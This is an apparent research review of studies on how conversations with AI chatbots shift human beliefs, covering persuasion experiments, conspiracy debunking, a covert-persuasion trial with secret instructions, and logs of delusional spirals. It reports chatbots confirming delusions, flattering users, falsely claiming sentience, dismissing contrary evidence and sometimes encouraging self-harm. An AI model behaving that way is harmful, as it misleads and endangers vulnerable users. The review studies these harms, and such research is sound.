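Convergence is good evidence that talking to an ordinary assistant doesn't usually push people further in the direction they already lean. It is weaker evidence that people are reasoning well. If their initial views were too strong, moving towards the middle corrects them, and the smaller errors on the seven objective questions suggest that some of this happened. But people who consult the same adviser also tend to converge when the adviser is wrong.

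A chatbot that habitually suggests round, moderate numbers would bring people with opposite leanings closer together by anchoring both on its answer. Two of the conversations that Conlon and Schwardmann publish show how this could happen. A participant who was leaning towards keeping most of the $1,000 in savings said that a fall in share prices would be upsetting. The chatbot suggested a split of 80% savings and 20% shares, and the participant chose exactly that. Another participant was leaning towards contributing little to a shared fund. The chatbot suggested 40 to 50% as a middle course, and the participant contributed $1.61 out of $3, or 54%. Both suggestions may have been sensible, but neither contained new information about the decision.

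On the 23 decisions without an objectively correct answer, convergence may not be desirable. A cautious saver and a keen investor have good reason to split their money differently. If a chat makes their choices more similar, one or both may have moved away from the choice that suits them.

A better test would use questions with known numerical answers and have the AI sometimes give a wrong one. If people converge on the wrong numbers as readily as on the right ones, they are probably following the AI rather than weighing its reasons.

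The tests based on belief trajectories can't resolve this either, because these participants stated only which way they were leaning before making their choices. Nobody recorded a first choice, so the data also can't show how far any one person moved, or whether some went further in the direction they were leaning while others reversed their decisions.

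## Experiments that record belief before, during and after a conversation

Asking people to report a belief on the same scale before and after a chat shows how far each person moved, which Conlon and Schwardmann's data could not show. In most of these experiments, researchers instruct the AI to change people's minds. The results show how easily it can do so, but whether people were right to change their minds depends on what the AI told them and how much of it was true.

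### Conspiracy beliefs before and after a chat

Much of this research builds on a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*. People who believed a conspiracy theory rated their belief and explained their reasons. GPT-4 then argued politely against those reasons. Average belief fell by about a fifth and was still lower two months later.

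Facts seem to have been essential. *Just the Facts* (2026) includes a version of the experiment in which the AI had to persuade people without evidence or reasoning. Some still changed their minds. One participant's belief fell from 83 to 39 after the AI opened the chat by comparing the moon landing conspiracy to a thrilling book or film, while another's stayed at 100. But Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) report in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* that, on average, the effect disappeared when the AI gave no counterevidence. This fits the finding by Rathje and colleagues that flattering and disagreeable chatbots had different effects on political attitudes only when they gave facts.

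*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) studied belief in conspiracy theories too new for anyone to have properly refuted. One experiment ran in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and another about a week after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The main analyses cover 472 people with conspiratorial views of the first event and 1,042 with conspiratorial views of the second. Each person described their view, read an AI's summary of it, and rated their confidence that the summary was true from 0 to 100%. They then either discussed the event with a version of Google's Gemini instructed to talk them out of their view, read a list of 15 sourced facts, or debated with Gemini whether cats or dogs make better companions.

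Compared with the chat about pets, the debunking chat lowered belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment. Compared with the list of facts, it lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points. The chat about pets approximates a control without AI, as it did in the study by Rathje and colleagues.

In the Trump experiment, the AI had few facts to offer because almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives. Compared with chats about older conspiracy theories, it spent more of its messages on how little anyone knew, questions inviting people to reflect, and advice to rely on credible sources. A fall in belief can still be reasonable. Someone who is 70% sure of a plot and then realises she has no good evidence for it should become less sure.

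The experiments can't show that this is what happened, because the AI argued only against conspiracy theories, so people who give way to any articulate opponent would have produced the same result. In a separate 2026 study, Costello, Rand, Pennycook and others showed that an AI can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. Their own AI made mistakes. In 34 chats, it wrongly told the participant that Kirk had not been murdered.

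### Moving towards truth and towards falsehood

A large shift in belief can be rational. Suppose Nadia is 50% sure of each of many claims, half of which are true, and she asks about each one to an assistant that is right 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, she should move 30 points every time, either up to 80% or down to 20%. She ends up at 80% on four in five of the true claims and at 20% on the rest, for an average of 68%. Her average for the false claims is 32%, which is 36 points lower.

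A Bayesian's shifts and this gap are tied together. If p is her belief before the chat, q is her belief after it, and her starting view is accurate, then

average q for true claims − average q for false claims = average of (q − p)² / [p(1 − p)]

In the example, this is 0.3² / 0.25 = 0.36. The formula holds because a Bayesian with an accurate starting view is calibrated, so a share q of the claims she ends up giving probability q are true. The average of q is therefore (average of q²)/p among the true claims and (p − average of q²)/(1 − p) among the false ones. Subtracting the second from the first gives the formula.

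So the further people move, the more their confidence in true claims should differ from their confidence in false ones. If users who start at 50% move 30 points in whichever direction the AI argues, and end up equally confident in true and false claims on average, then they were responding to something that carried no information about the truth. The comparison requires claims with known answers and an AI that argues for both truths and falsehoods. Like the tests based on trajectories, it assumes that users started with an accurate idea of how reliable the AI was.

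Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment that comes close to this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They paid 888 people for correct answers to a quiz of ten two-option questions on trivia, optical and other illusions, and forecasts. Some people worked alone. Others chatted with a persuader, which was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the correct or the wrong answer. The people who chatted knew that their partner could be a human or an AI and might or might not be helpful. A follow-up experiment used DeepSeek v3 and some different questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

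| Persuader | People working alone | Persuader argued for the correct answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer | Average of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 70.2 | 82.4 | 55.1 | 68.8 |
| Human | 70.2 | 78.0 | 62.4 | 70.2 |
| DeepSeek (follow-up) | 75.3 | 83.6 | 57.8 | 70.7 |

Claude raised accuracy more than the human persuaders did when arguing for the truth, and lowered accuracy more than they did when arguing for a falsehood.

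Claude roughly doubled the odds that people would choose its answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. People chose Claude's answer 82% of the time when it was correct, compared with 70% for people working alone, and 45% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 30%. Claude therefore moved people 12 points towards the truth and 15 points towards falsehood. The gap between 82% and 45% doesn't show that people resisted the falsehoods, because people working alone already chose the correct answers much more often than the wrong ones.

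The last column shows how people did overall when truthful and deceptive arguments were equally common. A Bayesian who understands her source can't expect to do worse by listening to it, since she can always ignore it. People who heard human persuaders did no better than people working alone. Those who heard Claude did about 1.4 points worse than people working alone, which could be chance, and those who heard DeepSeek did 4.6 points worse. The arguments changed many answers, but people didn't tell sound arguments from misleading ones well enough to benefit.

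In the participants' defence, they weren't allowed to look anything up, and most people have reason to expect a partner to be right more than half the time. They also seem to have learned, since Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success in arguing for correct answers hardly changed. After participants had stayed at least 80% confident of a correct answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% before. Nadia should likewise trust an assistant less after it contradicts something she is sure of. Jones and colleagues found no such learning among people who got no feedback.

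In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to everyday research than talking to an assistant that deliberately deceives people half the time. They asked 1,147 people in the UK how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Participants then researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or an internet search engine, and rated all the statements again.

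Researching a topic increased people's belief in true statements about it and reduced their belief in false ones, compared with topics they hadn't researched. Chatbots and search engines did this about equally well, but the estimate is not very precise. Research widened the gap in belief between true and false statements by 0.26 in the units of the statistical model. The difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13, so a chatbot could be anywhere from about a third less effective than a search engine to about 50% more effective.

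In further trials with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to support the user's existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen view. Neither instruction detectably changed how well people told true statements from false ones. This is surprising given the results of Liu and colleagues. One possible reason is that these participants were looking for information, and a chatbot that takes their side can still give accurate facts when asked.

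The UK results depend on both the user and the chatbot. Beliefs became more accurate largely because the chatbots, like the websites, were mostly right about these topics. The quiz tested the user's own ability to detect a false argument, which offered little protection.

### Persuasion by number of claims

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes an AI persuasive, and whether persuasive AIs are also accurate, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In their experiments, 76,977 people in the UK rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with an AI instructed to persuade them of a particular position. The experiments covered 707 issues.

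An AI told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a control group. When it was also told to focus on facts and evidence, it moved them by 10.6 points. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points. Set-ups that produced more checkable claims per conversation were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim.

Another AI model, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all the claims as accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

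When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive, so falsehoods don't necessarily persuade better than truths. The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making so many claims, perhaps because an AI that has used up the good evidence for its side turns to worse evidence.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AIs with human persuaders, including champion debaters. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points. When the researchers limited it to human message length and writing speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants did little to filter out inaccurate claims. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion,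 and with people's feeling that they had learned a lot. People were also barely more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

These figures are correlations, and the participants were judging policies, which have no correct answer. The figures still agree with the quiz results. A person can't check 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation, and it is reasonable to believe most of what a usually accurate source says. But the number of claims is poor evidence for the conclusion if the AI could have produced as many for the other side. Someone impressed by the number makes the same mistake as the simulated users who treated a chatbot's hand-picked facts as a fair sample.

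### Belief after each message

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used a platform called PersuasionTrace to ask people how much they agreed with a statement, from 0 to 100, before the conversation, after each message from the AI, and again at the end. The statements included "Social media are making people stupid". GPT-5 argued against the side the participant had taken, usually over four messages.

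The researchers grouped the trajectories by shape and found two patterns. In one group, 44 people barely moved, ending about 4 points closer to the AI's side. In the other, 40 people moved a long way early on and then partly drifted back, ending about 44 points closer. The overall average of about 23 points is not typical of either group.

The large early movement could be reasonable, since the first message probably contains the most new information. The drift back suggests volatility more strongly. Suppose a user's belief goes from 30 to 80, then to 72 and 70. If beliefs regularly fall back after a jump like this, they violate the martingale property, and the jump was too big. The fall may also have happened because people had time to think of objections to the first message, not because of the AI's later messages.

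Noise in the ratings could produce the same shape. The researchers grouped people by their trajectories, so anyone whose early rating was too high by accident was more likely to be put in the group that moved a lot, and then to seem to drift back. One remedy is to group people by their first rating after the AI speaks and look for drift only from the second rating onwards. Another is to look at people who rate the same statement while discussing something unrelated, as Moore and colleagues' control participants did, because their ratings show how much answers fluctuate without relevant arguments.

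The two groups may not be distinct types of people either. The method, k-means clustering, divides any set of trajectories into as many groups as the researcher requests, even if people vary smoothly from stubborn to persuadable. Moore and colleagues say that the groups mainly reflect how much people's beliefs changed overall, and that detecting finer differences in the shape of the trajectories would require more data.

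Asking the question so often may also have changed the answers. Moore and colleagues suggest that it could encourage people to keep their ratings stable, which would make them look less volatile than ordinary users. It might also make some people feel that they should have changed their minds. Asking a random half of the participants only at the start and the end would show whether repeated questioning affects their final ratings, but not how it affects the ratings in between. Because the ratings express agreement with loosely worded opinions, it would be hard to justify treating them as probabilities in a test of excess movement.

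The people whose beliefs moved a lot had received more emotional messages, after adjusting for their starting views. That would be worrying if emotion rather than evidence had moved them. But this finding is tentative, because in a separate analysis of 32 participants, emotional appeals had no clear relationship with the total change in belief.

Beliefs can appear much more stable when measured over weeks. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italians discussed climate change, health misinformation or maths anxiety with the same AI once a week for four weeks. After each conversation, they rated the strength of their initial arguments from 1 to 100. Their conviction changed little from week to week, which Carrillo and colleagues interpret as partial anchoring on their first opinions.

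That interpretation is uncertain, because ratings of conviction can't show whether the AI gave people good reason to change their minds. The platform also offered participants ready-made replies that challenged the AI, such as one asking whether it was sure, which may have helped them resist. The first rating came after the first conversation, so any change during that conversation would not appear in the series.

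### What remains weeks or months later

Much of the effect of a persuasive conversation fades. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. For the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 people again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

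A Bayesian with a perfect memory would not expect her beliefs to drift back like this, but anyone who knew these figures could predict, right after a conversation, that most of the change would disappear. People may have overreacted at first. They may also have forgotten the arguments, which most versions of the reflection principle allow for, or come across new information that brought both groups closer together. The follow-ups can't distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that a rating taken minutes after a chat is a poor predictor of what someone will believe the next year.

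Costello and colleagues tested whether their debunking chats affected later beliefs about other events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police arrested a second gunman. Among the 270 original believers who answered a new survey, those who had received the debunking chat had about half the odds of thinking that the truth would be hidden from most people. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked about a shooting at a church in Michigan and found no effect. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower after the debunking chat, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for which participants had returned.

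Even a clear reduction in conspiracy beliefs would be hard to interpret, because a person who becomes less suspicious of everything will believe fewer false conspiracy theories but also miss more real conspiracies. A widening gap between belief in true and false claims would be a better sign of improved reasoning.

### Judging claims after the AI has gone

*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) measured that gap with and without the AI's help. About 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore judged news items, some of which paired a genuine photograph with a false caption. One group then went through the items with a chatbot that asked about the picture, the caption and the source before giving its verdict. Other groups got links or a written explanation, and a control group got no correction.

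Immediately afterwards, the chatbot group had improved the most at telling true from false, but only by about 0.1 standard deviations. A week later, without the chatbot, the group's advantage had disappeared. In India and Singapore its performance had declined relative to the control group, and in India this was true even for claims the chatbot had never discussed. Jaidka and colleagues suggest that people remember trusting the verdict but don't learn the method behind it. The decline was greatest for the chatbot and smallest for the links, which fits this explanation, although the experiment didn't measure whether people had practised the method.

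Rani and colleagues found a larger decline over a month. Their 67 participants judged whether news headlines and images were real or fake, discussed them with GPT-4o, and then judged new items alone. Accuracy rose by an average of 21% with the AI's help. By the fourth week, unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower than at the start.

Rani and colleagues conclude that the AI damaged people's ability to detect misinformation. The evidence supports that conclusion only if people who judged news without AI over the same month kept their accuracy. Participants may have got bored, or the later items may have been harder, and each person judged only a handful of new items per session. Participants also had good reason to rely on the AI while it was available, because the researchers had already removed the six items it got wrong.

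Both findings concern whether people can still catch an AI's mistakes, and neither means that people became less rational about any particular claim. A third result, from an earlier experiment described by Jaidka and colleagues, concerns overconfidence. In that experiment, 894 people in the United States and India received the same political information either from a chatbot or as a list. The chatbot group felt more confident and thought they had learned more, but were worse at telling true claims from false ones. The chatbot format therefore seems to have raised confidence without improving judgment.

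### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In nearly all these experiments, researchers choose the topic and pay people to talk about it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose the topics themselves. They built an assistant that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and 3,160 American voters used it for a month before the experiment began. Then, for eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version that followed secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally into the conversation. The other participants kept the ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

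Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect could be zero. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points. On an average of three questions, a more sensitive measure, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, just large enough to be significant in the researchers' planned one-sided test. The open conversation's effect was 0.36 standard deviations.

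The main obstacle was that the assistant rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income, and did so in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. After five weeks, just a third of the group had encountered basic income, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to everyone's home screen. Even then, 40% of the group never encountered it.

Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who did encounter the message was still only 0.068 standard deviations, so rarity was not the only reason. The covert messages were also much weaker, with about 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Another difference was timing, because participants gave their opinions straight after the open chat, while many in the covert group had last read about basic income days or weeks earlier. If the 21 points faded as fast as GPT-4o's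 effect did in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 8 or 9 points would remain after a month, which is still far more than 1.

In an earlier test on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the assistant. A version that presented social media favourably shifted their opinions by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced version, and a difference of 0.10 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

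The weekly surveys showed no sign that small influences were building up. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, by contrast, people gradually took on an AI's bias, but every exchange there concerned the same judgment. Participants in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

The experiment gives us reason to worry less about a company steering its users' opinions on a subject they rarely mention. It is weaker evidence about flattery, because this assistant argued against its users and had to wait for the subject to come up. A flattering assistant can agree with whatever opinion the user raises.

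## Evidence from real conversations

Records of ordinary use show what people choose to discuss with an assistant, including paranoid and grandiose ideas that would be unethical to encourage in a study. But users rarely state their beliefs as probabilities, so researchers have to infer those beliefs from the text.

### Reality distortion in 1.5 million chats

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind. It analysed 1,499,397 randomly sampled consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The study looked for signs that people were handing moral judgments or personal decisions over to the AI, and for "reality distortion", the part that concerns belief.

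A conversation has reality distortion potential to the extent that the AI limits the user's ability to see the world accurately. The table shows the four levels, with examples based on the rating instructions.

| Level | What the assistant does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings | Tells a user who fears a brain tumour that headaches have many causes, and recommends a doctor |
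| Mild | Flatters, or leaves minor errors unchallenged | Agrees that an election had "unusual patterns" without explaining why the fraud claims were rejected |
| Moderate | Validates questionable beliefs or leaves serious misperceptions unchallenged | Agrees that a clicking television may mean the neighbour is spying |
| Severe | Confirms delusions or invents information | Praises a user's plan to bet his life savings on the moon predicting the price of Bitcoin |

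Role-play and coding errors don't count, but confident claims about what another person secretly thinks do, because they are factual claims the assistant can't verify. Objections from the user can lower the rating, but it mostly describes the assistant's behaviour, so a conversation could still be rated "severe" if the user silently dismissed the advice about Bitcoin.

To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read the chats. Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 110,233 for Claude Opus 4.5 to rate. To check the ratings, one person rated 50 other conversations on seven scales, three for distortion and four for risk factors such as emotional attachment to the AI. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is a loose test, because on a four-level scale someone who always answered "mild" would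 be within one level of every rating except "severe".

Opus found severe reality distortion potential in about 1,140 conversations, which is 0.076% of all conversations and 1% of those it read. If Opus wrongly rated just one in 200 of the conversations it read as severe, about half of the 1,140 would be mistakes. A check on 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate that low. The screening also missed some cases. In a separate test, Haiku discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe for some kind of distortion. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

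They also looked for signs that users had adopted a distorted belief, and found them in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720. Some users wrote things like "you've opened my eyes". Others appeared to have ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of what they now believed. The researchers think the true rate is probably higher, because people can act on a false belief without telling the AI. But it could also be lower, because they had tested the classifier used to find these signs on only a handful of examples, and users who write "this makes so much sense" may just be being polite.

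Opus screened moderate cases as well as severe ones for adopted beliefs, and moderate cases were much more common, so dividing 0.048 by 0.076 does not give the share of severe cases that led to a false belief. The researchers' summary of reality distortion draws on 7,200 moderate or severe conversations. If those are nearly all such conversations found, about one in ten showed signs of an adopted belief.

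The AI most often validated what the user already thought, and seldom invented anything outright. For example, it wrote "CONFIRMED" when someone described being stalked by a network of relatives and government agencies. Users usually asked for this validation, built on it and rarely tested it, and most of these conversations escalated. The spirals simulated by Chandra and colleagues follow the same pattern.

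### From conversations to people

Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. The same arithmetic gives 48,000 a day with signs of an adopted belief. Both figures assume that the chatbot behaves like Claude did in December 2025 and that people use it for the same things. The second assumption matters a lot because the rates vary by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of Claude's traffic. A chatbot that people used mainly for personal advice could have a much higher overall rate.

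These rates are per conversation, and the share of people affected could be very different. Suppose everyone has one conversation a day. If each conversation has the same independent 0.076% chance of severe distortion, 1 − 0.99924³⁶⁵, or 24%, of users would have at least one severely distorted conversation in a year. If instead one user in 1,000 has such a conversation on 76% of days and nobody else ever does, the rate per conversation is still 0.076%, but only 0.1% of users are affected. The first case would call for a general improvement in the assistant's answers, and the second for finding and helping a small group. The study can't distinguish them, because it analysed each conversation in isolation.

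OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so the user rate implies about 560,000 people a week.

The figure includes anyone who showed signs of psychosis or mania while using ChatGPT. Both occur without chatbots, so the figure doesn't estimate how many people ChatGPT made delusional. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve, and that when a condition is this rare, even a highly accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

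### A rising trend with several explanations

Anthropic keeps most conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied the trend over time in a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Signs that distortion had actually occurred also became more common that summer, then declined late in the period.

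The increase came soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the researchers don't attribute it to those models, because it happened over several months and a change in the model alone should have produced a sudden jump. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain it either, because the rates also rose within the riskiest topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

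The trend could even have arisen because models made fewer mistakes. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 rated chats involve distortion and 500 are complaints about failed tasks. If the failures stop and those users no longer leave ratings, the same 20 chats rise from 2% of the sample to 4%.

Users gave a higher share of thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. They gave a much lower share to conversations with signs that they had acted against their own values, such as by sending an AI-written message and then regretting it. This makes sense, because people who regret a message know that something went wrong, while people who have adopted a false belief usually don't. A company that relied on user ratings to find distorted beliefs would therefore miss many of them.

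### Logs from people who had delusional spirals

Moore and colleagues studied the most severe cases, using the chat logs of the 19 people mentioned earlier. They found some participants by advertising a survey about chatbots that unintentionally cause harm, and others through journalists and the Human Line Project, a support group for people emotionally harmed by chatbots. They left out logs with no apparent evidence of delusion. The study can therefore describe what happens in a spiral, but not how common spirals are or who is at risk.

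The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, the longest with 5,067 messages. The researchers read samples and wrote 28 codes, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to have feelings. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then applied the codes to every message. On a test set of 560 messages, it agreed with the majority of three human raters 78% of the time. Half of the test set was chosen from messages Gemini had flagged, and the human majority rejected about a third of those labels. Gemini's mistakes were mostly false alarms, so the percentages that follow are probably too high.

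Gemini classified 15.5% of users' messages as showing delusional thinking. The chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of its messages and misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2%. Averaged over participants, more than 70% of chatbot messages were labelled with at least one of six codes for sycophancy. But one of those codes is for restating what the user has said, which isn't necessarily flattery, so both this figure and the 80% that Konigsberg quotes overstate how often the chatbot flattered people.

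All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and about half developed pseudoscientific theories. After the chatbot explained some physics wrongly, one user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. Another, as a careful reasoner should, showed the chatbot articles and other people's accounts that contradicted its claims to be sentient. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something others wanted to suppress.

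The researchers also found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Users who were already absorbed may have been more likely both to express affection and to keep talking, so this doesn't show that romance prolonged the conversations.

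The consequences outside the chats included one participant's suicide and damage to others' relationships and careers. The researchers confirmed by hand that users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 10%.

About 81% of the chats where the model was known were with GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in 2025. The GPT-5 chats in these logs also showed sycophancy and delusions, but there was too little data to compare the two models.

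### Who keeps a delusion going

*The Dynamics of Delusion*, a second analysis of the same 19 people, estimates how much each delusional message raised the odds of later ones. The user's delusional messages had a strong effect on the chatbot that faded quickly. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer, and it was the larger of the two after about two turns. The strongest effect overall was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones. On average, this effect roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would endorse a delusion, while the chatbot's effect on the user multiplied the user's odds by about 1.5.

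Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that has no memory of its own claims and responds only to the opinion the user has just voiced. If *The Dynamics of Delusion* is right, real chatbots also sustain delusions by staying consistent with what they have already written, so starting a new conversation might help. However, one participant maintained a delusion across conversations by pasting the same ritual text into each new chat.

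These estimates show which messages tended to come before others, but not what caused them. A user who has stopped sleeping might become more delusional over several days and draw more delusional replies along the way, and the statistical model could wrongly attribute part of this to the chatbot. The labels also describe only what people wrote, not how firmly they believed it.

### Cases from clinics, courts and the press

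Psychiatrists have found similar cases among their patients. Moore and colleagues cite a review of case notes from a large psychiatric service, which identified 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of the "AI psychosis" cases at one large medical centre involved people in their first episode of psychosis. Such people may be especially vulnerable, but to judge that we would need to know what share of all the centre's patients with psychosis were in their first episode, and whether first-episode patients used chatbots more than the others did.

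Other accounts come from users and their families. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI that alleged harms including delusions. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* collects accounts from ChatGPT users who had delusions. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) analyses online discussions of the chatbot's sycophancy, about 2.56% of which concerned delusions. One person described a friend who, after long conversations with ChatGPT, began sharing AI-written text about quantum loopholes and alternate realities. The 2.56% reflects what people chose to write about, so it doesn't measure how many users become delusional.

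These reports and the chat logs leave little doubt that some people develop delusions while a chatbot agrees with them, but they are much weaker evidence about how many would have stayed well without the chatbot.

### When people and AI learn from each other

A chatbot might also distort beliefs across a population. Suppose thousands of people wrongly tell an assistant that a lake is 1,200 metres deep, and its developer trains the next version on their chats. The new version gives the same depth, and the users take this as independent confirmation of their belief. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this loop will eventually entrench false beliefs.

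In their model, users estimate an unknown number and take a new, imperfect measurement at every step. The AI combines everyone's estimates, giving more weight to more confident users, and announces the result. The users then combine this result with their own measurements, not realising that it already includes their earlier estimates.

Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each user's stated certainty, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's. If each of n users states one unit of certainty, the AI gains nλ₁ units and each user gets back nλ₁λ₂. If nλ₁λ₂ is 1 or less, new measurements eventually outweigh early errors and everyone's estimate converges on the truth. If it is more than 1, each user gets back more certainty than they put in every round. Early errors then gain weight exponentially, while each new measurement adds only a fixed amount, so the group becomes sure of a wrong answer.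 With 100 users, weights of 0.11 are enough to cause this, because 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21.

This makes lock-in look easier than it probably is, because it relies on the AI becoming surer as more people repeat the same thing. If the AI instead averaged its users' certainty, λ₁ would be 1/n and the condition would reduce to λ₂ > 1, so lock-in would require users to trust the AI's conclusions more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge three other factors that work against lock-in: people's tendency to give each opinion less weight in a larger group, fact-checking, and AI abilities that don't come from human opinions.

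They also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano playing people with opinions taken from r/ChangeMyView. Another copy played an authority that read all the opinions and announced a summary. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale. In the run on whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier, opinions began on both sides, averaging near the middle, and ended around 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the researchers had told the simulated people how far to trust the authority, and the simulated people received no new evidence. The simulation shows that language models can behave this way under such instructions, but it doesn't show that people do.

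### Fewer different ideas in WildChat

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models on a website that gave access to ChatGPT. They extracted the concepts in the messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion. If the loop exists, people's ideas should become less diverse, and the trend in diversity should turn downward whenever OpenAI's newly trained models replace older ones.

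Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo. The second prediction had more support, since the trend turned downward at all three version changes the researchers could test. To check that the results weren't due to different people arriving, they then followed the most active 1% of users individually. Diversity fell after version changes on all six measures, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the data partially support the hypothesis, but they aren't yet certain why the drops occurred.

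A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides being trained on more recent human text. If it is better at one kind of task, people may use it more for that task, and their messages will become more alike even if their beliefs don't change. Diversity of concepts is also only an indirect measure of belief. Two people with opposite views on abortion can mention the same concepts, and a group that replaces several false theories with a true one becomes less diverse while its beliefs improve.

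### What a transcript leaves out

None of these studies observed the same people without the AI. Suppose one user in 1,000 would become convinced this month that someone is following them, with or without a chatbot, and all of them tell a chatbot about it. The logs would show one such user per 1,000 even though the chatbot had caused none of the cases, and they would look much the same if it had caused all of them. Logs also can't identify people whom a sensible reply kept from becoming delusional, since nobody knows what they would otherwise have believed.

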